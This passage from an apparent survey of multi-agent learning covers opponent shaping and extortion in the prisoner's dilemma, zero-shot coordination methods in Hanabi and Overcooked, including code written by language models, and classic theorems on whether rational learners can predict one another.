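LOLA raised both players' payoffs when it met a naive learner, but a shaper can also use its influence to exploit the other agent. In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered policies for the prisoner's dilemma that fix the ratio between the two players' gains. A player using one such policy cooperates with probability 0.8 after both cooperated, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.5 after defecting alone, and 0 after both defected. In a long game, this player's gain over the −2 that each gets from mutual defection is three times the other player's.

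If the other player always defects, it and the extortioner both earn −2. If it always cooperates, it earns −1.57 and the extortioner earns −0.71, which beats the −1 from mutual cooperation. A naive learner therefore learns to cooperate. But two extortioners of this kind both end up at −2, because they can't each gain three times as much above −2 as the other unless both gain zero.

M-FOS learned extortion when it trained against naive learners. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that once a learner was cooperating consistently, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the experiment, M-FOS averaged about −0.48 and the naive learner about −2.17, so the learner would have done better by always defecting. Lu and colleagues note that a player could in principle resist extortion by recognising that the extortioner can change its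 policy too, and punishing the extortioner.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reports that the researchers hadn't expected LOLA to rediscover tit-for-tat or M-FOS to rediscover extortion. It adds that M-FOS could easily have discovered extortion first, since theorists had described it only ten years earlier. Neither strategy was hard to find, because a policy with a one-round memory has just five probabilities, but nobody had programmed either one in.

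An agent's training partners strongly influence whether it cooperates or exploits. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners after training against them, while two M-FOS agents that train together learn to reciprocate.

Lee and colleagues produced both behaviours in one system, DUOS, by using reinforcement learning to discover the update rule itself. After training, DUOS needs only its own payoffs and experience, whereas LOLA also needs the other agent's payoffs. (Agents can also cooperate by inferring during play whom they are facing, as in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026).)

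Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 93%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original games depended on how DUOS's policy had changed over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, which is less surprising given that each agent received credit for the average of both payoffs when training against copies.

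How well a shaper does also depends on the game's payoffs. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments that included M-FOS and SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS. In the stag hunt, no outcome gives a player more than joint stag hunting, so a shaper gains nothing by exploiting its partner. M-FOS came first in that game with an average of 3.67. In Chicken, driving straight at someone who swerves earns 4, mutual swerving earns 3, and a crash earns 0. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to drive straight, and DUOS didn't give way to them, so it mostly crashed and earned about 0.1 a round against each. The naive learner swerved, earned 0.98 against each of them, and finished second of seven overall, just ahead of DUOS.

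## Training against many partners and inferring which one is present

Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crashed so often in Chicken because both had trained only against naive learners and had learned mainly to exploit them. The two methods also scored lowest in Chicken when each played a copy of itself. Training against one kind of partner had in effect given them a fixed conjecture that the other driver would give way. An agent that trains with many different partners can't rely on a single guess, so it can benefit from learning to tell them apart.

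### Conventions that strangers don't share

Most cooperative agents learn through self-play, where one training process controls all the players and improves them together. If a game has several equally good equilibria, each training run settles on one more or less by chance. The agents coordinate well with the partners they trained with, but often not with agents from another run.

A standard test is the card game Hanabi, where players try to build five coloured stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can exchange only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain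 colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such arbitrary conventions handshakes.

Self-play has another problem besides clashing conventions. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out that a self-play policy typically does well only in the situations that its own play leads to. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in the original Overcooked cooking game. On one map, self-play agents averaged 163 with their training partners and 59 with agents from other runs. Gessler and colleagues then recorded situations from games between agents from different runs and started training episodes from those situations, while still training each agent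 only with its own partner. The average with agents from other runs rose to 140, closing most of the gap even though the agents had never seen how strangers act.

### Measuring the loss and growing a population

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this effect before it became a topic of its own, and called it joint-policy correlation. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they repeated the same training run with several random seeds, paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, and put the average scores in a matrix. The diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of agents that trained separately. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the share of reward lost is (D − O)/D.

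In a game of laser tag between independent learners, the loss was 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest, where each agent saw less of the game. In an apple-gathering game it was only 0.3%, presumably because the agents hardly needed to coordinate.

To reduce the loss, Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains each agent against a growing population. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

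1. Estimate the payoffs of every combination of policies in the population by simulating games.
2. Use these payoffs to choose a probability for each policy of each player.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning as an approximate best response to opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

The probabilities in step 2 are the conjecture. If all earlier policies have equal probability, PSRO is a version of fictitious play that counts whole policies instead of actions. If the probabilities form an equilibrium of the payoff table, the new policy may overfit to that equilibrium, so Lanctot and colleagues keep a minimum probability on every policy.

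A faster version trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. With ten levels, the loss from playing with strangers fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. On the largest map, agents that had trained together scored slightly less than under independent learning (18.7 instead of 20.2), but agents that had not trained together scored much more (15.9 instead of 5.7).

PSRO makes agents less dependent on particular partners, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to a good equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it gives the same result as level-k reasoning that starts from random play. Every new policy hunts hare, so the population never contains a stag hunter.

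Training against a population fits zero-sum games more naturally, because the main danger in them is exploitation. Lee and colleagues added a similar stage to DUOS. In each of six rounds, they trained an opponent to exploit the current learning rule, then trained the rule against a mixture that included these exploiters. In repeated matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, this reduced their measure of DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

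### Removing arbitrary choices

If agents can't train together, their designers can still choose a training method that makes separately trained agents compatible. Hu and colleagues call the problem of finding such a method zero-shot coordination. The designers can agree on a learning rule in advance, but not on the policies it produces, and the agents have to coordinate when they first meet.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates its method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine, and two such agents from separate runs match only a ninth of the time, so they get 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9.

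Other-Play finds the tenth lever by training an agent with partners whose labels have been shuffled. Let φ be a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of actions and situations that leaves the game unchanged. Other-Play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the expected return of the pair and φ is drawn at random from all the symmetries. Shuffling the nine best levers makes it impossible to agree on one of them, but the tenth always stays the same.

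Under this objective, B can be the best choice in the penalty game, even though coordinating on A or C gives a higher payoff. Swapping A and C leaves the game unchanged, so a player who chooses A meets a partner who is equally likely to choose A or C, and earns (10 + k)/2 on average. If k is below −6, B is better. When k is −100, two strangers playing a single round can do no better than 2 on average. Claus and Boutilier's agents also settled for 2, but that was a failure because they could have learned to coordinate on 10.

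Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule. The proof assumes that actions have no meaningful labels, so a learning rule can't favour one relabelling over another. When people asked for an English city all name London, they are relying on the kind of label that this assumption excludes. Other-Play also assumes that the partner was trained for zero-shot coordination and that both designers know the game's symmetries.

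Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method uses the fact that swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. It raised the average score between agents trained separately from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Other-Play can still leave arbitrary conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

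Finding a game's symmetries can be difficult, and some useful equivalences between policies aren't simple relabellings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to a broader class of symmetries that an algorithm learns. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead encourage agents to pay attention to the same conspicuous objects, which gives agents that haven't trained together something to coordinate on.

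### Filling a pool with possible partners

Another approach is to train an agent with a large pool of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return when the partner is drawn from the distribution of human policies. Nobody knows this distribution, so designers have to substitute their own.

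Fictitious Co-Play, introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains 32 agents by self-play and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. It then trains a new agent as a best response to these 96 partners. The method assumes that unfamiliar partners differ from each other roughly as agents from separate training runs do, and that less skilled partners resemble agents that haven't finished training.

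Some other methods reward variety among the pool's members. ROTATE, a method included in *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for this kind of research, keeps generating teammates that target the agent's current weaknesses. *PopGen* (2026) reports that larger pools in Overcooked were more diverse and raised the score with the worst unfamiliar partner, although gains in the average score levelled off beyond a pool of four.

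An agent can also use the pool to identify its partner during play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups partners by behaviour, prepares a response to each group, and selects a response after inferring what the partner is trying to do. If the groups are too coarse, the agent can't distinguish partners that need different responses. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), a partner's policy is fixed but may support several conventions, so the agent has to explore to find out which ones the partner can follow.

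### Results on harder coordination problems

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations. They designed OvercookedV2 to test coordination itself, by showing the recipe to only one of the two cooks. In the "demo" kitchens, the informed cook can reveal the recipe only through the ingredients it uses. In the "button" kitchens, it can give up some reward to display the recipe. In the "feedback" kitchens there is no reliable signal, but both cooks see whether a delivery succeeded, so they have to develop a code as they play.

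In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models tools for writing and running code and asked each to write a program that would cooperate well with programs written independently. Each run lasted up to two hours, and the model could test its program only with copies of that program or with partners it wrote itself. The table compares these programs with earlier methods in three of the six kitchens. Each cell gives the score with the agent's own partner, then the average score with partners from other runs. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

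| Method | Demo kitchen | Button kitchen | Feedback kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-Play | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 45 / 13 | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 |

The programs scored highest with unfamiliar partners in all six kitchens. Some signalled a convention, detected when the partner departed from it, and switched to another. Fictitious Co-Play agents did poorly even with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy may be unlike any partner in the training pool, and add that their pool was fairly small.

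Programs written by different language models coordinated better than the best earlier methods did across their own runs, so programs from separate runs probably don't match only because the same model made the same arbitrary choices. The models still share much of their training text, which may help their programs coordinate as a common culture helps people who name London. Memory of the particular kitchens can't fully explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts and its programs still beat all the earlier methods.

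The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, the programs did much better with copies than with strangers, and the gap was larger for more capable models.

### Inferring a partner within a single game

In these cooperative games, everyone gains if the agent identifies its partner correctly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Marissa Weis and colleagues at Google studied agents whose interests conflict. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the last section, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

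Each learning agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy that remembers only the previous round. The fixed policy's five probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it has. The agent is a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next from everything that has happened in the game so far, so it can adapt to an opponent during a game even though its weights change only between games.

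The main learning algorithm, predictive policy improvement, uses one network to predict the game and to choose actions:

1. The network learns from recorded games to predict the next observation, the next reward and the agent's own next action. Let p(a | x) be the probability it gives to action a after history x.
2. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds following each possible action. The average simulated return is Q(x, a).
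3. It chooses action a with probability proportional to p(a | x) exp(βQ(x, a)), with β = 0.01.
4. After 20,000 games, a newly initialised network learns from all the games recorded so far, and the process repeats for 30 phases.

Because β is so small, the policy changes slowly. If one action earns 10 points more than the other in the simulations, its odds rise by only about 10%. The next network learns to imitate the improved behaviour, so the changes build up over many phases. The first network starts with 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

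Learners trained on the mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other. The same happened with a standard actor-critic method that doesn't predict its opponents explicitly. The fixed opponents can't have taught them to cooperate unconditionally, because by my calculation, cooperating in every round beats defecting in every round against only about 7% of these random policies.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation with three experiments:

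- **Inference.** They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify an opponent from its behaviour and move to a best response within the game.
- **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, much as M-FOS extorts naive learners.
- **Cooperation.** They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and later weight updates reinforced the change.

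In the mixed pool, the random policies force a learner to remain adaptable. Because it adapts, other learners can gain by extorting it, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

The learners defected instead when the fixed policies were removed, so that they had no need to infer anything. They also defected when each learner was told at the start whether it faced another learner and, if not, the exact probabilities of the fixed policy.

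The second result supports the explanation, but it could have another cause. Without labels, a learner has to start every game with the same behaviour, so what it learns against fixed policies carries over to other learners. With labels, it can treat learners as a separate case and learn to defect against them. This difference could explain the result even if inference during the game had no effect. The test without fixed policies is harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement, because Weis and colleagues also changed the initial training data from games between random policies to random sequences of actions.

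*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also found that identity information can hinder cooperation, in a setting where agents choose their partners. It gives a different explanation, which is that cooperators had to learn to deal with each of several agents, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit just one.

### Does this extend beyond the prisoner's dilemma?

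Weis and colleagues tested only this one game, with two players and small networks. The actor-critic version was also less stable. In the third experiment, its extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. No one seems to have published a replication yet. Lee and colleagues cite the method but didn't include it in their tournaments.

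The mechanism depends on extortion, so it may not work in games like the stag hunt, where a shaper gains nothing by exploiting its partner. In Chicken, mutual extortion could end in crashes, as it did when M-FOS and SHAPER played copies of themselves. Unlike the extortioners in the third experiment, though, those agents hadn't first trained against each other.

Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as one in which each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that the agents' own policies produce. They prove that certain forms of it exist under standard assumptions, but this doesn't determine whether the agents cooperate. Suppose both networks predict defection with certainty in every situation. Each agent's policy multiplies the network's probability of cooperating by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero and both agents defect as predicted. Predictions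 of unconditional cooperation would come true in the same way, so correct predictions are compatible with very different outcomes, as in a conjectural equilibrium.

### The pool is itself a conjecture

A training pool determines what an agent expects from strangers. Even random policies, like those in Weis and colleagues' pool, amount to a specific prediction about partners. In the stag hunt, only one in six of those policies would make hunting stag every day better than hunting hare every day. An agent would have much more reason to try hunting stag if the designers instead filled the pool with partners who usually return a favour.

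The training pool also limits how well the agent can infer its partner's policy. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma retaliates ten rounds after each defection. An agent trained only with partners that remember one round defects once, sees no reaction, and may conclude that it can keep defecting safely. If it does, it will have defected ten times before the retaliation starts, and the partner will retaliate for each defection. A neural network extrapolates from similar partners it has trained with, unlike an agent that weighs a fixed list of types, but this may or may not work.

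Chirra and colleagues found that the difference can be large in Hanabi. They paired each method's agents with agents from other runs, with bots trained on human games, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players use.

| Method | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
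| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Same, given the human conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. Agents from separate runs of this method coordinate almost perfectly with each other, as do agents from separate runs of self-play with extra randomness, but both kinds do badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. A high score across runs therefore shows only that agents trained by the same method can coordinate with each other.

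Giving Claude a written description of the conventions raised its score with that bot from 14.87 to 20.25, but slightly lowered its score with the other human-like bots. The description was a more specific conjecture about the partner, and those other bots didn't fit it. The last row comes from a neural network that learned by self-play while also imitating code based on the conventions. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot scores with itself (21.05).

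Testing with held-out partners doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to choose those partners too. Chirra and colleagues point out that a test pool can be diverse and new to the agent and still not resemble the partners it will actually meet.

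## Theorems on when rational learners can predict one another

Instead of choosing a pool of partners, a designer could give the agent a prior that covers almost every policy a partner might follow and have the agent update it by Bayes' rule. Since the 1990s, game theorists have proved several theorems about whether this can work when both sides are learning.

People sometimes summarise these theorems as "rational agents can't learn to play an equilibrium". That runs together three different claims:

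- The agents never learn to predict each other's next actions.
- Play never settles near an equilibrium.
- Play settles at an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one.

Two hunters who hunt hare every day fit only the third description, because they predict each other perfectly. Players who use fictitious play in matching pennies choose heads and tails about equally often in the long run, as they would in equilibrium. But neither player randomises, so a forecast of 50% is wrong in every round. In Shapley's cycle, the players predict badly and never settle, but their combined payoff is higher than at the equilibrium.

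### A prior with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved the main positive result. It assumes that the players repeat a game forever, and that each knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. It also assumes that the priors are compatible with the policies the players actually follow. A grain of truth is enough, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the others' actual policies. Under these assumptions, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play approximately as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

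Even a tiny grain of truth limits how often a learner can forecast badly. Suppose a hunter gives a probability of 1% to her partner's true policy, which is to hunt stag every day. The product of her daily forecasts of stag is the probability she gave in advance to everything he has done so far. This product can never fall below 1%, because the true policy alone contributes that much. Every day on which she puts the chance of stag at 80% or less shrinks the product by at least a fifth. That can happen on at most 20 days, because 0.8^21 is less than 0.01.

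The players can still be wrong about reactions they never see, as when the hunter never discovers that her partner plays tit-for-tat. Kalai and Lehrer show that some Nash equilibrium nevertheless produces approximately the same play, so these errors don't affect the conclusion about equilibrium.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their priors, as it does on the initial weights in fictitious play, and the theorem doesn't settle it. Suppose two hunters care only about today's payoff, and each thinks the other either always hunts stag or always hunts hare. They hunt stag forever if both start with an 80% belief that the other hunts stag, and hare forever if both start at 70%. In both cases they meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition and predict each other perfectly from the second day on.

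### No prior can cover everything

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a simple argument that no prior lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. For any rule that forecasts whether the opponent will choose heads or tails, there is a possible opponent who chooses heads whenever the rule puts the chance of heads at 50% or less, and tails otherwise. In every round, the rule gives this opponent's actual choice a probability of at most 50%.

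Every prior must therefore leave some policies out. This is harmless if no sensible opponent would use them, but it's hard to be sure of that when the opponent is learning too. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) describe the circularity in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. Alice's prior has to include Bob's policy, which depends on his beliefs about her, which depend in turn on her prior. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of policies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponent's policy comes from that set.

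Nachbar's theorem, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 1997, shows how difficult this is. It concerns two players in a repeated game, each with a set of policies that the other considers plausible. Nachbar asks for three things:

1. If both players follow policies from these sets, each learns to predict how play will continue.
2. Each player has a best response to its own beliefs within its own set.
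3. The sets are varied and don't favour any particular equilibrium. If a policy is in a set, so are its simple variants, such as one that plays tails whenever the original plays heads. The two players' sets follow the same principles, and for every policy that randomises, a set also contains a version that doesn't.

If neither player has an action that is always at least as good as their other actions, and the players are impatient enough, no beliefs satisfy all three requirements. In many games, including matching pennies, this is true however patient the players are.

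Nachbar illustrates the conflict with matching pennies and three policies: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. A player that gives each policy some probability can learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best response to that belief, because a player that sees its opponent play a long run of heads should exploit the pattern, and these policies ignore past play.

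Suppose player 1, who wants to match, assigns probability 0.4 to always heads and 0.3 to each of the other two policies. Player 2, who wants to differ, assigns probability 0.4 to always tails and 0.3 to each of the others. In the first round, player 1 expects heads, so it plays heads. Player 2 expects tails, so it also plays heads. In the second round, player 1 puts the chance of another heads at 86% and plays heads again, while player 2 now expects heads and switches to tails.

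Player 1 has now seen one heads and one tails, so it is certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin, the only hypothesis left. It therefore expects to do equally well with either action and may keep playing heads. If it does, player 2 plays tails forever, and player 1 loses every round while still forecasting a 50% chance of heads. Player 2 meanwhile predicts player 1 almost perfectly. Play has settled into a fixed pattern that isn't an equilibrium. Two players who both want to match can get stuck on different actions in the same way.

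*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extended the theorem to players who only approximately maximise their payoffs and may randomise. In the proof, any policy a player might follow has what Nachbar calls an evil twin, an opposing policy against which it does badly. A player who learned to predict the evil twin would want to change policy. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a policy that doesn't randomise is any best response to it.

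If the sets are varied enough, the opponent's set contains an evil twin for every policy in the player's set. A player who can learn to predict every policy in the opponent's set can also learn to predict these evil twins. No policy in the player's set can then be a best response to the player's beliefs.

Adding more policies to the set that players try to learn to predict doesn't help. If the set contains every policy that remembers one round, a best response must use a longer history, and adding policies with longer memories makes the best response more complicated again. Eventually the set contains the best responses, but by then it is too large for anyone to learn to predict all its members. Fictitious play has the same problem because it is equivalent to best responding to a certain kind of prior over opponents who ignore the past.

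Nachbar claims only that the theorem means we can't rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. Two players whose beliefs are already in equilibrium can both predict and optimise, but then learning hasn't explained how they reached equilibrium. The problem also doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma with impatient players, since defecting is best whatever the other player does.

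### Rational players who don't know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's theorem restricts which policies the players consider plausible, but Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that prediction can fail for any prior and any learning rule. In their example, two players play matching pennies for prizes instead of money. Player B buys player A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, or a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

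The formal version starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which both players give every action positive probability in every equilibrium. Each payoff shifts once, before play begins, by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and learn only from the actions they observe.

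Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts for the next round goes to zero, so the definition allows occasional bad forecasts. The player also only has to know roughly what probabilities the opponent is using, not which action the opponent will take.

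The argument is simplest when players care only about the current round. Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, and A expects tails next. A wants to match, so it plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, it foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast was wrong. Both forecasts can be accurate only if at least one player randomises.

But a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.03 to A instead of 1, and its other payoffs are the usual 1 and −1. A is then indifferent only if it forecasts that B will play heads with probability exactly 2/4.03, or about 0.496. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so A's learning rule can produce at most about a million forecasts. Because A's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that any of these forecasts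 makes A exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds.

The proof is harder for patient players, because they might follow complicated patterns that involve no randomness and that the opponent can sometimes predict. It relies on the game being almost zero-sum. Each player can expect to get about zero by tossing a coin every round, and the two payoffs add up to about zero, so if both players predict well, neither can expect much more than zero. But a player who could confidently predict the opponent's next action could expect more than zero by winning that round and tossing coins afterwards. Both players can therefore predict well only if both randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires their payoffs to take exact values that have probability zero.

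The players fail to predict a particular opponent's next action. An outside observer may see nothing unusual, because long-run frequencies can still approach the equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play, and so can the players' beliefs. If A correctly averages over all the payoffs that B might have, it may put the chance of heads close to 50%, because some types of B would play heads and others tails. That forecast is reasonable for the population of possible opponents but wrong for almost every individual opponent.

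*The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that when players don't know each other's payoffs, we should ask whether their beliefs are in equilibrium rather than whether their true policies are. Under this standard, many of the paradoxes about combining prediction with optimisation disappear, but it drops the requirement that forecasts match what the opponent actually does.

### Learning rules that ignore the others' payoffs

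Unlike the previous results, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) doesn't assume any rationality. A learning rule is uncoupled if the way a player changes its policy depends on everyone's current policies and on its own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Nearly every rule in the earlier sections is uncoupled, although LOLA and COLA aren't. The paper proves that if an uncoupled rule changes policies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness or any memory beyond the current policies, it can't converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

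The proof for games with a few actions uses a version of Jordan's three-player game. Each player chooses between two actions, and player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player takes each action with probability one half. The argument compares this game with a slightly different one:

1. In the second game, player 3 earns 1.083 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1's equilibrium probability has to rise to 0.52. The others stay at 0.5.
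2. A rule that converges in the second game must leave player 1 where it is when it is at 0.52 and the others are at 0.5.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule it also stays at 0.52 in the original game.

In the original game, therefore, if any one of the three players drifts away from one half while the other two stay there, it has no tendency to return. This means that the diagonal entries of the matrix of derivatives are all zero at the equilibrium. For the equilibrium to attract nearby play, every eigenvalue of that matrix would need a negative real part. That is impossible because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero.

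This theorem is about convergence rather than prediction, since the players always know one another's current policies and can still fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Uncoupled rules do converge to one in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. Some uncoupled rules, including no-regret learning, also reach the set of correlated equilibria, where players' actions can depend on shared signals, in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, that coordination has to come from either the kind of equilibrium or the learning process.

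### A cooperative partner who keeps adapting

Most of the examples so far involve some conflict, and results might be better when both players want the same thing. Loftin and Oliehoek study a player, Alice, who knows the payoffs but not the policy of her partner, Bob. Her adaptive regret is how much more she would have earned, on average, by taking the best single action from the start, allowing for how Bob would have reacted.

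If Bob can punish one early mistake forever, Alice may have no way to avoid regret. One possible Bob cooperates only if she never plays B, and another only if she never plays A, so whichever action she plays first, one of them would never cooperate with her. Loftin and Oliehoek rule out such partners by assuming that Bob is open-ended, which means that if Alice commits to an action forever, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action, not on what she did before.

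Even so, they prove that Alice can't be sure of learning to cooperate. In a game with N actions, both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended policy for Bob that gives her an adaptive regret of at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ can be as small as we like. With three actions this is about 0.06 per round, with ten it is 0.32, and with many actions it approaches one half. With two actions the bound is zero, so this formula doesn't rule out success in a game like the stag hunt.

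Bob achieves this by taking longer and longer to settle down. If Alice tries an action for 100 rounds, he may need 200 before he starts to match her, and if she later tries one for 1,000 rounds, he may need 2,000. She can find out how well an action does in the long run only by committing to it, and it may be the wrong one.

Earlier algorithms avoided the problem by assuming some limit on how long Alice has to wait. This assumption rules out partners who use fictitious play, because they can take longer to switch the more rounds they have counted.

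In the theorem, the Bob who defeats Alice has a policy designed to defeat her algorithm. A partner with the same goal would have no reason to adopt such a policy, so the theorem doesn't show that fictitious play itself prevents cooperation. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest replacing the time limit with the assumption that Bob adapts rationally towards the shared goal.

### Learning only what a rational partner would do

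*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) makes a similar point about Nachbar's evil twins. In a game where both players earn 1 for matching, the evil twin of a player who always chooses A always chooses B. This twin also earns nothing, so a rational partner who could predict the first player would never behave that way. Norman therefore drops the requirement that players can learn to predict every policy in the set, and requires only that they can learn to predict the play that results when both optimise.

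The change matters in some games but not in others. The table gives three payoffs for one player in a single round. The first is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on the player, who knows the opponent's probabilities and best responds to them. The other two are the most the player can get from a single action that the opponent foresees.

| Game | Lowest payoff the opponent can force | Foreseen action, hostile opponent | Foreseen action, self-interested opponent |
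|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (1 or −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Matching game (1 or 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Nachbar's theorem applies to players with any amount of patience if the second number is lower than the first, as it is in matching pennies and the matching game. In the stag hunt the two are equal, so only the version for impatient players applies. Norman's weaker requirement still leads to a contradiction if the players are impatient and the third number is lower than the first. Of these three games, only matching pennies meets the condition on the numbers. In that game the evil twin acts in its own interest, and Norman calls it an evil genius.

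Norman also proves a positive result for games in which the equilibria in pure actions are exactly the outcomes where both players choose the same action, such as the stag hunt. Suppose both players know that the other's policy depends on at most the last κ rounds, and they start with uniform priors over all such policies. If κ is large enough, this set contains approximately optimal policies whose play both players learn to predict, and play approaches an approximate equilibrium. In the proof, the players randomise until their actions match, and match forever after that. They need to know a limit on each other's memory, because otherwise an opponent could always start behaving in a new way.

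The result doesn't guarantee that two hunters will both hunt stag. Norman's other example, based on work by Alvaro Sandroni, does lead to the best outcome, because each player initially believes that the other strictly reciprocates. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players' priors determine which equilibrium they reach.

### Giving up exact optimisation

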